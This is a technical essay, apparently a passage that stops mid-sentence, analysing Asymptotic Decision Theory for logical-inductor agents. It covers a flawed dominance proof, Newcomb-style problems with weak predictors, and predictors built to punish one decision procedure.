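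### Where the proof fails

For problems that do qualify, the proof begins by sorting the candidates into classes. Two candidates belong to the same class if the expected difference between their payoffs goes to zero:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}_t\bigl(F_t(A_t)-F_t(A'_t)\bigr)=0.$$

Suppose there are four candidates, with limiting payoffs of 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The first two form the best class. Because the list is finite, a positive gap separates the best class from the rest, in this case 0.2. The proof takes an η smaller than this gap. As the estimates approach their limits, every candidate outside the best class eventually falls below the soft argmax's cutoff and gets zero weight, so from then on SADT mixes only candidates from the best class.

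So far the argument is sound. The proof then takes the first candidate *A* in the best class and concludes that SADT's behaviour approaches that of *A*:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}|\mathrm{SADT}_t-A_t|=0.$$

If this were true, continuity would complete the proof. SADT would act more and more like *A*, so its payoff would approach *A*'s, which is as high as any candidate's.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because members of a class have the same payoff but may behave completely differently. For example, "always take *a*" and "always take *b*" can both earn 0.8, but their even mixture stays at a distance of 0.5 from each, however many rounds pass. Continuity guarantees only that agents with similar behaviour get similar payoffs. The proof would need the converse, that agents with similar payoffs behave similarly.

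This gap can matter because a mixture of equally good candidates can be worse than its members when the environment responds to the distribution itself. In ordinary decision problems, each action has a fixed payoff, so mixing two actions worth 0.8 gives an expected payoff of 0.8.

### The matching game

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* demonstrates the failure with a game in which the agent must make the same move as its opponent, and the opponent's distribution over moves is the same as the agent's. Each player takes *a* with probability *p* and *b* with probability 1 − *p*, and they draw their moves independently. They both take *a* with probability *p*² and both take *b* with probability (1 − *p*)². If matching pays 1 and failing to match pays nothing, the expected payoff is

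$$g(p)=p^2+(1-p)^2=1-2p(1-p).$$

The candidates are "always *a*" and "always *b*". Putting either one in both players' places guarantees a match and a payoff of 1, so the two candidates are in the same class and the soft argmax converges to an even mixture. At *p* = 0.5, SADT's payoff is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Each candidate's average lead over SADT therefore approaches 0.5, and SADT dominates neither. Making η smaller doesn't help, because the two estimates approach each other and the weights become equal for every positive η.

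The game meets all the hypotheses of the theorem. Both candidates are convergent, and an agent whose distribution approaches *p* has a payoff that approaches *g*(*p*). The payoff is also continuous, because moving *p* by some amount changes *g* by at most twice that amount, so δ = ε/2 satisfies the condition. Ruling out sharp thresholds therefore doesn't exclude this game.

Continuity even guarantees the bad result. If we add a third candidate, "toss a fair coin", its payoff in *F* is 0.5, so it is not in the best class and the soft argmax gives it no weight. SADT then mixes the other two candidates evenly, so it behaves exactly like the coin tosser and, by the continuity condition, must receive the same payoff.

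SADT doesn't detect the problem because it ranks candidates by what each would earn alone and never compares those figures with its own expected payoff. The reality filter doesn't detect it either, because the embedder's payoff for the agent and the real payoff are both 0.5.

The loss grows with the number of actions. With ten actions and a constant candidate for each, the soft argmax gives each action a probability of 0.1. The two players then match with probability 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, while each of the ten candidates earns 1.

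### Whether another proof could exist

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* calls the dominance theorem wrong "and not in a fixable way". In the comments, a reader who at first thought the 2016 proof might be valid asked which step was wrong. Appel quoted the step that infers equal behaviour from equal payoffs and pointed to the matching game. The reader agreed that the step was an error but said that something like the proof might still work.

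The commenter made this remark while discussing Appel's other counterexample, an environment that punishes one particular decision procedure. They argued that nobody could build that environment against the 2016 agent, whose limiting behaviour may not be computable. The objection doesn't apply to the matching game, which puts the distribution it receives into two places and never has to predict anything. The theorem as stated is therefore false, though a similar theorem might still be true for a narrower class of environments or a different agent.

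Appel's 2018 agent avoids this counterexample because it outputs an action, and the embedder for this game puts that same action into both places. Even if the agent switches unpredictably between *a* and *b*, the two players always switch together, so it earns 1. The agent could still choose to consult a random-number generator, but the expected payoff of that action is only 0.5 if the players get independent draws, so the ordinary argmax doesn't select it. The counterexample with the hostile environment does defeat the 2018 agent.

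The loss of the dominance theorem also matters for the result Appel proved a month later in *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, which compares ADT with the argmax agent of the true embedder. If that argmax agent dominated all the candidates, ADT would also do at least as well as they do. Without the 2016 theorem, this dominance is not guaranteed, and ADT may be matching a poor performer. A commenter on the sequel objects that falling behind the argmax agent is a useful measure of failure only if that agent's strategy is the best available, and suggests returning to comparisons with other agents in general. The matching game supports this objection, because an agent that did exactly as well there as SADT would have no regret relative to SADT but would earn half of what it could get by always making the same move.

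### Environments in which the theorem holds

The next few arguments, which are not from the ADT literature, test possible repairs. Like the original proof, they concern the payoffs that the inductor expects. One repair is to require the payoff function to be *quasi-concave*, meaning that a mixture never earns less than its worst ingredient. The proof then no longer needs SADT to act like a member of the best class. If every candidate in the mixture has a limiting payoff of 0.8, the mixture earns at least 0.8, and SADT dominates every candidate.

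This repair also works when candidates are only almost tied. The soft argmax mixes only candidates whose estimates are within η of the best, so if the payoff is quasi-concave, SADT loses at most η in the limit.

With two actions, a continuous payoff is quasi-concave if it never rises again after it has begun to fall as *p* goes from 0 to 1. This is true of every problem in which each action has a fixed payoff. It is also true of an environment that pays *p*², and of the reverse of the matching game, in which the two players must make different moves. The payoff in that game is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero for both constant candidates and 0.5 for the even mixture, so averaging the candidates helps. But requiring quasi-concavity excludes the matching game, along with other environments that reward an agent for being predictable, whichever action it settles on. An example is two copies of a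 program that have to agree on a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on.

A different repair is to require that all the best candidates approach the same behaviour. Several candidates can still be best, such as "always *a*" and an agent that takes *b* with probability 1/*t*. Any mixture of these two also approaches "always *a*", so the false step in the proof becomes true and the rest follows from continuity. This requirement doesn't restrict how the environment responds to mixtures. In the matching game, a very small change to the payoffs is enough to satisfy it. If the payoff is 1 for matching on *a* and 0.98 for matching on *b*, "always *a*" is the only best candidate.

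In this case, however, the guarantee depends heavily on η. With η = 0.05 and the weighting described earlier, "always *a*" gets a weight of 0.05 and "always *b*" a weight of 0.03, so SADT takes *a* with probability 0.625. Its expected payoff is

$$0.625^2+0.98\times 0.375^2\approx 0.53.$$

Either candidate would have earned at least 0.98. An η of 0.02 or less solves the problem here, but for any fixed η there is a matching game whose prizes differ by less than η. The theorem would be true in the limit as η goes to zero, but an agent with any particular η could still lose nearly half the available payoff. Letting η shrink from round to round within a single agent would avoid this, because η would eventually fall below any gap between the best candidate and the rest. It would not help with an exact tie, where the gap is zero.

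### Breaking ties without mixing

The remaining option is to change the agent so that it commits to one of the tied candidates. The false step already compares SADT with the *first* candidate in the best class, so a natural idea is to make the agent copy that one. An ordinary argmax with a tie-breaking rule wouldn't achieve this, since the inductor's estimates may never be exactly equal. The agent could instead copy the first candidate on the list whose estimate is within η of the best. In the matching game both estimates approach 1, so the agent eventually copies whichever constant candidate comes first and earns 1.

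This generally works for a fixed embedder that doesn't depend on η. There are only finitely many gaps between the candidates' limiting payoffs. If η doesn't equal any of them, the agent can eventually tell which candidates are within η of the best, and it copies the same one from then on. If η is also smaller than the gap between the best and second-best limiting payoffs, that candidate is one of the best.

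A problem arises when the environment has access to η, as it must if it contains another copy of the agent. In one matching game, the opponent guesses the agent's move by sampling from the inductor's prediction of it. Matching on *a* yields 1, and matching on *b* yields 1 − 2η*q*, where *q* is the inductor's current probability that the agent will take *b*. Suppose "always *b*" comes first on the list. The inductor predicts the constant candidates' moves with certainty, so it expects 1 from "always *a*" and 1 − 2η*q* from "always *b*".

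The agent copies "always *b*" when 2η*q* is at most η, that is, when *q* is at most one half, and "always *a*" otherwise. So it takes whichever action the inductor assigns the lower probability. This makes *q* settle near one half, because traders can profit from any other price. The opponent's guess is then right only about half the time. With η = 0.05, the agent earns about 0.49, while the two candidates earn 1 and 0.95. This environment satisfies the continuity condition, and its payoffs for convergent agents converge. A theorem for the fixed-order rule would need another condition to exclude it, such as forbidding embedders that depend on η.

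A rule that gives weight to the agent's current choice does better. Demski's average decision theory, which keeps a running average of each strategy's payoff, includes such a rule. In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, he proves that it converges if the averages do. Once the averages have nearly stopped changing, no other strategy gets far enough ahead of the current one for the agent to switch.

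SADT could do the same with the inductor's estimates, copying its current candidate until another leads by more than η. Once every estimate is within η/2 of its limit, a lead of more than η means the new candidate has a strictly higher limiting payoff. Each later switch therefore raises the limiting payoff of the copied candidate, and since the list is finite, there can be only finitely many switches. The agent ends up copying one candidate whose limiting payoff is at most η below the best. By continuity, it receives that candidate's payoff.

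In the example with the guessing opponent, such an agent might start on *b*. The inductor learns to predict this, *q* approaches 1, and the estimate for "always *b*" falls to 1 − 2η. "Always *a*" is now ahead by 2η, so the agent switches to it. As *q* falls to zero, the estimate for "always *b*" returns to 1, but this only ties with "always *a*", so the agent doesn't switch back. The argument relies on the estimates settling. If switching always made the abandoned candidate look better than the new one by more than η, the agent could switch back and forth forever, and the environment would violate the requirement that payoffs converge.

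## Newcomb's problem with a predictor no stronger than the agent

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is reliable, one-boxers usually leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000, so evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing. *Causal decision theory* (CDT), which evaluates each action by what it causes, recommends two-boxing because the choice cannot change the opaque box's contents, and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

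The predictor in Newcomb's problem is usually much more powerful than the agent. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses a version called *agent simulates predictor*, which Gary Drescher described and Vladimir Slepnev formalized, in which more computing power appears to hurt the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor and find out what is in the opaque box before choosing. It then has no apparent reason to leave the $1,000 behind, so it two-boxes. The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, but it can work out by general reasoning that such an agent will two-box, so it leaves the opaque box empty. An agent too weak to run the simulation might have one-boxed and received the million.

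In the repeated version for logical inductors, action 1 stands for one-boxing and action 2 for two-boxing. The inductor that the agent consults also serves as the predictor:

$$U_t=1{,}000\cdot[A_t=2]+1{,}000{,}000\cdot\mathbb{P}_t(A_t=1).$$

The bracket is 1 if the agent takes action 2 and 0 otherwise. Dividing by 1,001,000 would scale the payoffs to between 0 and 1, but dollars are easier to follow. If the agent always takes action 1, the inductor learns to predict this and the payoff approaches $1,000,000 per round. If the agent always takes action 2, the payoff approaches $1,000.

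### How exploration leads to two-boxing

Garrabrant shows in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that an agent with forced exploration ends up with the smaller payoff in a lower-stakes version of the problem. The agent takes $5 or $10 and also receives $100 times the inductor's probability that it takes the $5, so always taking the $5 earns $105 and always taking the $10 earns $10. The same argument applies to the million-dollar version.

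As *Musings on Exploration* describes, the agent explores an action once it is sufficiently certain that it won't take that action. Traders can't foresee the exploration, because if they could tell that the agent was about to explore action 1, they would bid the price of action 1 above the cutoff ε, and the agent would not explore it.

Suppose the agent at first takes action 1 on 99 rounds in 100 and explores action 2 on the remaining one. The inductor gives action 1 a probability of about 0.99 on every round, including exploration rounds. An ordinary round therefore pays about $990,000 and an exploration round about $991,000. Bets conditional on action 2 settle on the exploration rounds, so the inductor learns that action 2 is worth $1,000 more, and the agent switches to it.

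Traders then learn that the agent has switched, and the price of action 1 falls. At a price of 0.5, action 1 pays $500,000 and action 2 pays $501,000. At 0.01, they pay $10,000 and $11,000. The agent has lost most of its income, but action 2 still pays $1,000 more, so the agent has no reason to switch back. The probability in the payoff formula is a constant that the agent can look up, and it is the same whichever action the agent then takes.

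The price doesn't fall to zero, because logical inductors are well calibrated. According to MIRI, if an inductor assigns about 30 percent to each sentence in a sequence and the proportion of true ones converges, it converges to about 30 percent. An agent that explores action 1 on 1 percent of rounds therefore keeps that action's price near 0.01, which brings in $10,000 per round and makes its average payoff $10,990. In general, an agent with exploration rate ε averages $1,000 + $999,000 × ε. It would earn more by exploring more, but it can't, because ε is fixed in its code.

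Reducing exploration over time only removes this accidental income. With an exploration rate of 1/*t*, the prediction is worth $100 on round 10,000, and its value tends to zero. The agent also cannot safely explore so little that it eventually stops. *Density Zero Exploration* explains that total exploration must be infinite, so that a trader who keeps betting against a good strategy loses arbitrarily large amounts. If the agent explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ on step *n*, it is expected to explore only once in total, which a sufficiently wealthy trader can survive.

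A stronger predictor would reverse the result. If it could foresee exploration, exploring action 1 would yield $1,000,000 and exploring action 2 would yield $1,000, so the agent would learn to take action 1. Garrabrant attributes the failure with a weaker predictor to the agent taking actions for two different reasons, either because they look best or because the exploration rule requires them. Exploratory actions are harder to predict, so their results are a poor guide to what happens when the agent takes an action because it looks best.

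He points out that the same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the opponent is about as powerful as the agent and tries to imitate it. If the agent starts by cooperating, the opponent can't predict its random defections, so they pay off and the agent learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to defect too, but the agent treats this as independent of its own choice.

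### Inserting a strategy in both places

ADT can avoid this with an embedder that makes the prediction depend on the strategy inserted:

$$F_t(c)=1{,}000\cdot[c_t=2]+1{,}000{,}000\cdot\mathbb{P}_t(c_t=1).$$

The candidate *c* appears twice, as the agent that acts and as the agent whose action the inductor predicts. (Appel's embedders formally take an action rather than an agent, but the expectations are the same with this payoff rule.) Inserting "always 1" gives $1,000,000, since the inductor assigns probability 1 to that candidate's action, and inserting "always 2" gives $1,000. The argmax agent of *F* therefore copies "always 1". Once the inductor has learned this, its expected payoff for the argmax agent is $1,000,000, and ADT takes action 1 if it uses *F*.

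*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* calls this the main success of ADT and explains it by the agent's belief that it will get whatever another agent gets if it copies that agent's strategy. An agent that reasoned more "realistically" would notice that two-boxing earns more on this particular round, and would earn less in the end. The essay attributes ADT's failures on other problems, such as chicken, to the choice of embedder. It also discusses whether the same belief causes those failures, but considers this doubtful. If the belief did cause them, any repair would probably undo ADT's success here.

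Appel's claim that ADT converges to one-boxing in this problem has a similar condition, which is that ADT learns to use the true embedder. Appel was also 90 percent confident that ADT wins in two related problems. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him afterwards. In XOR blackmail, a predictor sends a homeowner a letter demanding money if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter.

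### Two embedders that fit every observation

The proviso is harder to satisfy than it looks. The following calculation is not from the ADT literature. Let *H* be an embedder in which the prediction concerns ADT whatever strategy is inserted:

$$H_t(c)=1{,}000\cdot[c_t=2]+1{,}000{,}000\cdot\mathbb{P}_t(\mathrm{ADT}_t=1).$$

Inserting ADT itself into *F* or *H* gives exactly the real payoff, so no observation can make either fail Appel's original filter, provided the tolerance shrinks slowly enough. They differ only in what would happen if the agent used another strategy, which would change the prediction in *F* but not in *H*. If the list contains *H* but not *F*, the agent takes action 2 and its payoff falls to $1,000.

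If it contains both *F* and *H*, ADT compares the best payoff under each. Let *p* be the inductor's probability that ADT takes action 1. *F* gives $1,000,000 for action 1, and *H* gives $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 for action 2. At *p* = 0.9, *H* gives only $901,000, so the agent uses *F* and takes action 1. At *p* = 0.9995, *H* gives $1,000,500, so the agent takes action 2. The two payoffs are equal at *p* = 0.999. Traders push *p* towards 0.999 from either side, and the agent takes action 2 about once in a thousand rounds.

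Its average payoff is then about $999,001, nearly a thousand times what two-boxing earns. But this is $999 less than "always 1" earns, and the gap never shrinks, so strictly speaking ADT does not dominate "always 1". In Garrabrant's lower-stakes version, the balance is at *p* = 0.95, and the agent loses $4.75 per round out of a possible $105.

The additional filter in *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* makes the outcome much worse. Appel notes that one combined filter is enough for the proof. For each embedder, this filter compares the payoff from inserting the preferred action with the real payoff expected given that ADT takes that action, and weights the difference by the probability that ADT uses the embedder.

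*H* always passes because it gives the right payoff for both actions given the current price. *F* gives $1,000,000 for action 1, but on rounds when ADT takes action 1 the real payoff is $1,000,000 × *p*. The weighted difference is $1,000,000 × *p*(1 − *p*), which is $999 at *p* = 0.999, or about 0.001 on the scale from 0 to 1. Once the tolerance falls below that, *F* fails and the agent acts on *H*. The price of action 1 then falls until *p* is close to the tolerance, where *F* passes again because ADT rarely uses it. As the tolerance goes to zero, the agent takes action 1 at a rate that also goes to zero and ends up earning about $1,000.

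This doesn't contradict Appel's theorem, because *H* meets its conditions and ADT does as well as the argmax agent of *H*, which two-boxes. Appel observed that in the known toy examples, when the true embedder fails the extra filter, an equally accurate embedder in which the agent's action influences the opponent passes. With *F* and *H*, the embedder that passes is instead *H*, in which the action has no influence on the predictor.

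### When the predictor uses a threshold

Since the predictor pays in proportion to its probability, the problem satisfies the 2016 continuity condition. If an agent takes action 1 with probability *p* and the inductor has learned this, its expected payoff is $1,000 + $999,000 × *p*. Changing *p* by 0.001 changes the expected payoff by only $999. "Always 1" is the only best candidate, so the false step in the dominance proof does not affect the result. Given *F*, SADT converges to action 1.

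Newcomb's original predictor either fills the box or leaves it empty. It could do this without any discontinuity by filling the box at random, with probability equal to the probability it assigns to action 1. Suppose instead that it pays the full $1,000,000 if that probability is at least one half, and nothing otherwise. This illustrative variant does not come from the ADT literature.

| Probability of action 1 | Expected payoff, proportional predictor | Expected payoff, threshold predictor |
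|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.499 | $499,501 | $501 |
| 0.5 | $500,500 | $1,000,500 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

As an agent's probability of one-boxing approaches one half from below, its expected payoff approaches $500, but at exactly one half it is $1,000,500. This jump violates the continuity condition, as does a jump at any other threshold.

The best policy, tossing a fair coin, also has the least stable payoff. It would receive more than "always 1", since the predictor fills the box and the agent still collects the extra $1,000 half the time. But the inductor's price for the coin toss may be 0.5001 on one round and 0.4999 on the next, and the payoff would then keep jumping by $1,000,000. If this policy were a candidate, SADT could behave almost exactly like it and still receive a very different payoff.

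If the only candidates are "always 1" and "always 2", SADT approaches "always 1" and receives $1,000,000. The jump does no harm because "always 1" is far from the threshold. The theorem still excludes this problem because it requires continuity everywhere, while SADT only needs continuity near the behaviour it approaches.

### Whether a weak predictor is a fair test

In 2019, Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, argued about whether an agent should be expected to one-box against a weak predictor. Kosoy objected to the common practice in decision theory of assuming a model of the world and then asking how to act on it. She argued that an agent has to learn its model, so anyone who assumes that a predictor behaves in a certain way must explain how the agent could have learned this. She expected ordinary reinforcement learners to one-box in a repeated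 Newcomb's problem because one-boxing earns more money.

Demski asked what would happen if the predictor were something like a logical inductor and much slower than the agent. He worried that the agent would either settle on two-boxing or never settle. If it two-boxes, a model in which one-boxing would fill the box gives one-boxing a higher payoff than the agent is getting. If it one-boxes, a model in which the prediction is fixed gives two-boxing an extra $1,000. He connected this to ADT's failures outside the class of problems defined as fair. The example with *F* and *H* has the same structure, and there the agent does keep switching, though its losses are small under the original filter.

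Kosoy's own agents use *incomplete models*, which predict some features of the world and leave others open. The agent ranks these models by the payoff each can guarantee. She illustrated this with XOR blackmail. Suppose, for example, that termites do $1,000,000 of damage and strike in 1 percent of rounds. A model containing only this information guarantees an average loss of no more than $10,000 if the homeowner refuses to pay. In a second model, paying prevents termites. This model is consistent with everything the homeowner observes, but it can't guarantee a loss below $1,000,000 because it leaves open whether a letter will come. It therefore has no effect on what the agent eventually does.

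The same ranking helps in Newcomb's problem. A model that leaves the prediction open guarantees only $1,000, while a model in which steady one-boxing fills the box guarantees close to $1,000,000. The ranking helps less if the agent can look up the current prediction, as it can in the repeated version with an inductor. The first model then guarantees $1,000 more than the amount the prediction puts in the box, and an agent that considers one round at a time faces Demski's dilemma again.

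Kosoy's answer to Demski depended on how the predictor works. If it learns from the agent's past choices, the agent will one-box, because a predictor this weak falls within the agent's range of hypotheses. The agent can therefore learn that one-boxing for long enough makes the predictor fill the box. If the predictor only analyses source code and ignores the agent's choices, the agent will two-box, but Kosoy doubted that this problem was fair. She joked that one could write a "predictor" that always defects and add a code comment claiming that it defects only because it knows the agent will.

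Her case for one-boxing against a learning predictor is strong if the agent cares about later rounds. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. One-boxing then costs $1,000 now and brings $1,000,000 in the next round, so it is worthwhile unless the agent values the next round less than a thousandth as much as the current one. Garrabrant's agent also faces a predictor that learns from its past actions, but it can't benefit from this because it estimates only the current round's payoff. ADT also considers one round at a time, but with *F* it evaluates a strategy as if the predictor had already learned it.

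Demski then supposed the encounters were so far apart that the agent cared very little about the next one. It would two-box each time while wishing it were predictably a one-boxer, which he regarded as a failure of its reasoning. Kosoy replied that such an agent simply prefers the short-term gain. If the predictor's first guess is fixed and the first round matters most, the agent gets less of what it values by one-boxing.

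Demski accepted this for a predictor that starts out ignorant. But he wanted an agent that would also one-box against a predictor that had learned from similar problems and was likely to be right in the first round. Kosoy doubted that a much weaker predictor could be that reliable, since the agent could work out its prediction and do the opposite. Demski answered that the agent has no reason to do so and could instead decide early in its deliberation, while its reasoning is still simple enough for the predictor to follow. It could learn the value of this by practising on smaller problems.

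Kosoy thought this sounded reasonable and described a version that her agents could learn. The predictor sees the agent's internal state at the start of each round and simulates it from there. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program that needs more computing power than the predictor has. In that case the predictor may, for example, assume that the agent will two-box. The agent can then learn that the box will be full if it avoids such programs and one-boxes. Its extra computing power no longer hurts it, because it learns when not to use it. Demski was willing to drop purely logical versions of the problem as requirements and replace them with versions that an agent can learn about.

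They still disagreed about an agent that expects no further encounters. Demski argued that such an agent will two-box because it has no future rounds to consider, and that even a fairly weak predictor can predict this. If the agent can foresee which encounter is the last, the argument also extends back to many earlier ones. Kosoy's results concern agents that care almost as much about the future as about the present. She defended this focus by arguing that an agent that starts out ignorant otherwise has no time to learn.

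She was more confident two years later. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on risks from AI, she said that *infra-Bayesianism*, her theory of learning with incomplete models, "basically solves all the paradoxes", including Newcomb's problem. She said such a theory is needed because an agent has to work with all its hypotheses at once, so each must be simpler than the agent. None can therefore be a complete model of a world that contains the agent.

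## Boxes filled to punish one decision procedure

No agent does best on every problem, so claims of optimality have to be limited to *fair* ones. Under an early definition, a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on the action taken, not on how the agent chose it. According to Appel, the 2016 paper on ADT used this definition. But some environments that meet it are still hostile to one particular decision procedure.

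### Fair by the first definition

The pseudonymous writer drnickbone described several such environments, aimed at *timeless decision theory* (TDT), in *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012). Under TDT, an agent chooses as if it were also choosing for every simulation of its own reasoning, so it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. If a predictor leaves the opaque box empty whenever it detects an agent running TDT, the payoff depends on the agent's decision procedure and the problem is plainly unfair.

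In drnickbone's first example, the predictor has instead simulated a TDT agent facing the same choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxed and left it empty otherwise. The other box always holds $1,000. A TDT agent reasons that the simulation will choose as it does, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. Anyone else can work out that the opaque box is full, take both boxes and get $1,001,000. The boxes hold the same amounts whoever is choosing, so the problem is fair by the definition.

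A commenter objected that the other agents know something the TDT agent doesn't, namely that they are not in the simulation. Another commenter described a version that removes this difference by having the predictor toss a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent. The TDT agent one-boxes and the CDT agent two-boxes, so the opaque box is full half the time. TDT then averages $500,000 and CDT $501,000. (The comment gives $500,500 for CDT, which counts the certain $1,000 only half the time.) But TDT would gain nothing by imitating CDT, because the opaque box would then always be empty. Whatever the other theory does, each theory earns $499,000 more by one-boxing. CDT comes out ahead only because TDT's choice fills the box for both agents. The second commenter concluded that in such problems an agent that does as well as it can may still do worse than another agent.

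Changing the targeted program slightly is a poor defence. A copy of TDT with an extra comment in its code could distinguish itself from the simulated program and take both boxes. But programs that distinguish themselves from near-copies so easily might not cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, and the predictor could simulate the new program instead. The commenter who made these points thought the best suggestion so far was to change the definition of fairness.

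### How the argmax agent earns $5.05

Appel adapted the idea to ADT. The agent takes one of two boxes, one shiny and one blank, and values the shiny box itself at $10. A predictor has predicted which box a certain decision procedure would take and put $1,000 in the other. A deterministic agent that knows the prediction is about its own procedure expects no money either way, so it takes the shiny box for the $10. Agents using other procedures can take the blank box and get the $1,000.

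With the argmax agent as the target, the embedder is

$$F_t(x)=10\cdot[x=\text{shiny}]+1{,}000\cdot[x\neq \mathrm{am}^F_t].$$

The candidates are "always shiny" and "always blank". If *p* is the inductor's probability that the argmax agent takes the shiny box, then

$$\mathbb{E}_t(F_t(\text{shiny}))=10+1{,}000(1-p),\qquad \mathbb{E}_t(F_t(\text{blank}))=1{,}000p.$$

At *p* = 0.6, the shiny box looks worth $410 and the blank one $600, so the agent takes the blank box. At *p* = 0.4, the figures are $610 and $400, and it takes the shiny one. Traders can profit in both cases, and their bets push *p* until the two estimates are equal. Solving 10 + 1,000(1 − *p*) = 1,000*p* gives *p* = 0.505. The agent therefore takes the shiny box on about 50.5 percent of rounds, in a pattern that no efficient trader can predict.

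Each constant candidate earns $505 per round on average. The argmax agent always picks an empty box, because the predictor runs the same program and fills the other one. It gets only the $10 on 50.5 percent of rounds, an average of $5.05, so it dominates neither candidate. Appel's write-up gives 50.25 percent, $502.50 and $5.025, which is an arithmetic error, since at *p* = 0.5025 the shiny box would still look $5 better than the blank one. The error doesn't affect the argument.

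More experience doesn't help, because the agent's estimates are correct. Whenever it takes the shiny box, the blank one contains $1,000. The blank box holds $505 on average over all rounds, but it is empty whenever the agent takes it. Appel points out that every decision theory that inserts actions into a function of the environment has this weakness. An agent that used accurate conditional expectations would expect $10 from the shiny box and nothing from the blank one, so it would take the shiny box and earn $10 every round.

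The continuity condition doesn't exclude *F* either. The prediction stays the same whichever agent is inserted, so an inserted agent's expected payoff changes only gradually with its own probability of taking the shiny box. The 2016 requirement that payoffs converge works better against *F*, because "always blank" yields $1,000 on some rounds and nothing on others.

### Randomness that a predictor can foresee

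One of ADT's inventors pointed out, and Appel agreed, that nobody could build this problem against the 2016 agent, because that agent's limiting behaviour may not be computable. But this defence applies only to the limit. An agent with ε fixed at 0.01 is an ordinary program, and a predictor could run it if the agent made its random choices by a deterministic calculation.

The 2016 agents also had the advantage of outputting probability distributions. If an agent really randomizes its actions, a predictor can know the probabilities but not which action will be drawn. The 2018 argmax agent only appears to randomize. Its own inductor can't foresee its choices, but a predictor with more computing power can calculate each one exactly.

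Suppose that the agent takes the shiny box with probability *p* and the predictor guesses by making an independent draw with the same probability. They differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the agent's expected payoff is

$$10p+2{,}000\,p(1-p).$$

At *p* = 0.505 this is $505, a hundred times what the argmax agent gets and exactly what each constant candidate gets. So the agent's entire disadvantage came from the predictor's knowledge of the draw. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) gives a similar example based on the Death in Damascus problem. An agent can flee to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death goes wherever it predicts the agent will be. If the agent can toss a coin that Death can't predict, evidential decision theory recommends tossing it, which gives the agent a chance of escaping.

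Some of these problems still put a TDT agent at a disadvantage when it has access to real randomness. *Problematic Problems for TDT* gives a second example, in which the predictor puts $1,000,000 in whichever of ten boxes a TDT agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box in a tie. A TDT agent does best by taking each box with probability 0.1. The money is then in box 1, so the TDT agent has a one in ten chance of getting it, while any other agent can get it for certain by taking box 1.

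The same distinction appears in work on when causal and evidential decision theory agree. *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* considers agents that give more than a minimal probability only to actions with the highest expected payoff. A comment under *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* says the proof that the theories agree assumes that the agent knows the probabilities with which it acts and that it can randomize without interference. Demski, in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), calls the second assumption the hardest to accept. In the game with the shiny box, which Appel calls the evil problem, the inductor knows the right probability, 0.505, but the contents of the boxes depend on the draw itself.

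### Embedders without regret

While trying to prove that the argmax agent does well, Appel arrived at another definition of a fair problem. An embedder *F* is *regret-free* if, for every embedder *G*,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_t\bigl(F_t(\mathrm{am}^F_t)\bigr)-\mathbb{E}_t\bigl(F_t(\mathrm{am}^G_t)\bigr)\Bigr]\ge 0.$$

Both terms are expected payoffs in *F*, the first for the agent that optimizes for *F* and the second for an agent that optimizes for some other world *G*. In a regret-free embedder, the agent would gain nothing in the long run by being deluded about which world it is in.

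The evil problem fails this test. Let *G* be an embedder that gives 1 for taking the blank box and 0 for taking the shiny one. An agent that believes in *G* takes the blank box every round and earns $505 in *F*, while the agent with the correct belief earns $5.05. The difference in the formula converges to −$499.95.

The same construction works for any candidate *c*, because some *G* rewards doing exactly what *c* does on each round. So in a regret-free embedder, the argmax agent's expected payoff is eventually at least as high as any candidate's, up to a vanishing error. The false 2016 theorem was supposed to derive a similar result from continuity. Here the result follows almost directly from the definition, and the hard part is showing that a given embedder is regret-free.

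Appel rescues the evil problem by inserting the agent's action into the predictor as well. The $1,000 then always goes in the box that the inserted agent doesn't take:

$$G_t(\text{shiny})=10,\qquad G_t(\text{blank})=0.$$

This version is regret-free because the argmax agent takes the shiny box and no agent can get more than $10. The punishment applies to whichever agent is choosing, not just to one named procedure, so CDT and EDT do no better.

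Some research on prediction draws a similar contrast. Forecasting algorithms are often judged by *regret*, how much more they lose than some fixed rule would have lost. *Predictions as statements and decisions* notes that the usual calculation scores both the algorithm and the rule on the outcomes that actually occurred. If the forecaster's decisions influence those outcomes, the rule should instead be scored on the outcomes its own decisions would have produced. In the original evil problem, "always blank" gets credit for money that was there only because the argmax agent took the shiny box, whereas in the regret-free version it is scored on boxes filled in response to its own choice.

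Appel admits that the definition is inadequate for general use because it protects only the argmax agent. A predictor can punish some other decision theory X and still be regret-free. The argmax agent learns which box X would take and collects $1,000 from the other one, so it has no regret, while X gets at most $10. The definition could be made relative to the agent under consideration, but then reasonable games would count as unfair for simple agents. For example, a game of predicting alternating bits could count as unfair for an agent that can only guess 1.

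### The trade behind the September conjecture

Appel's Conjecture 1 assumes that every embedder on the list is regret-free. It states that ADT then dominates $\mathrm{am}^F$ on every embedder *F* that the reality filter doesn't eliminate, meaning every *F* with

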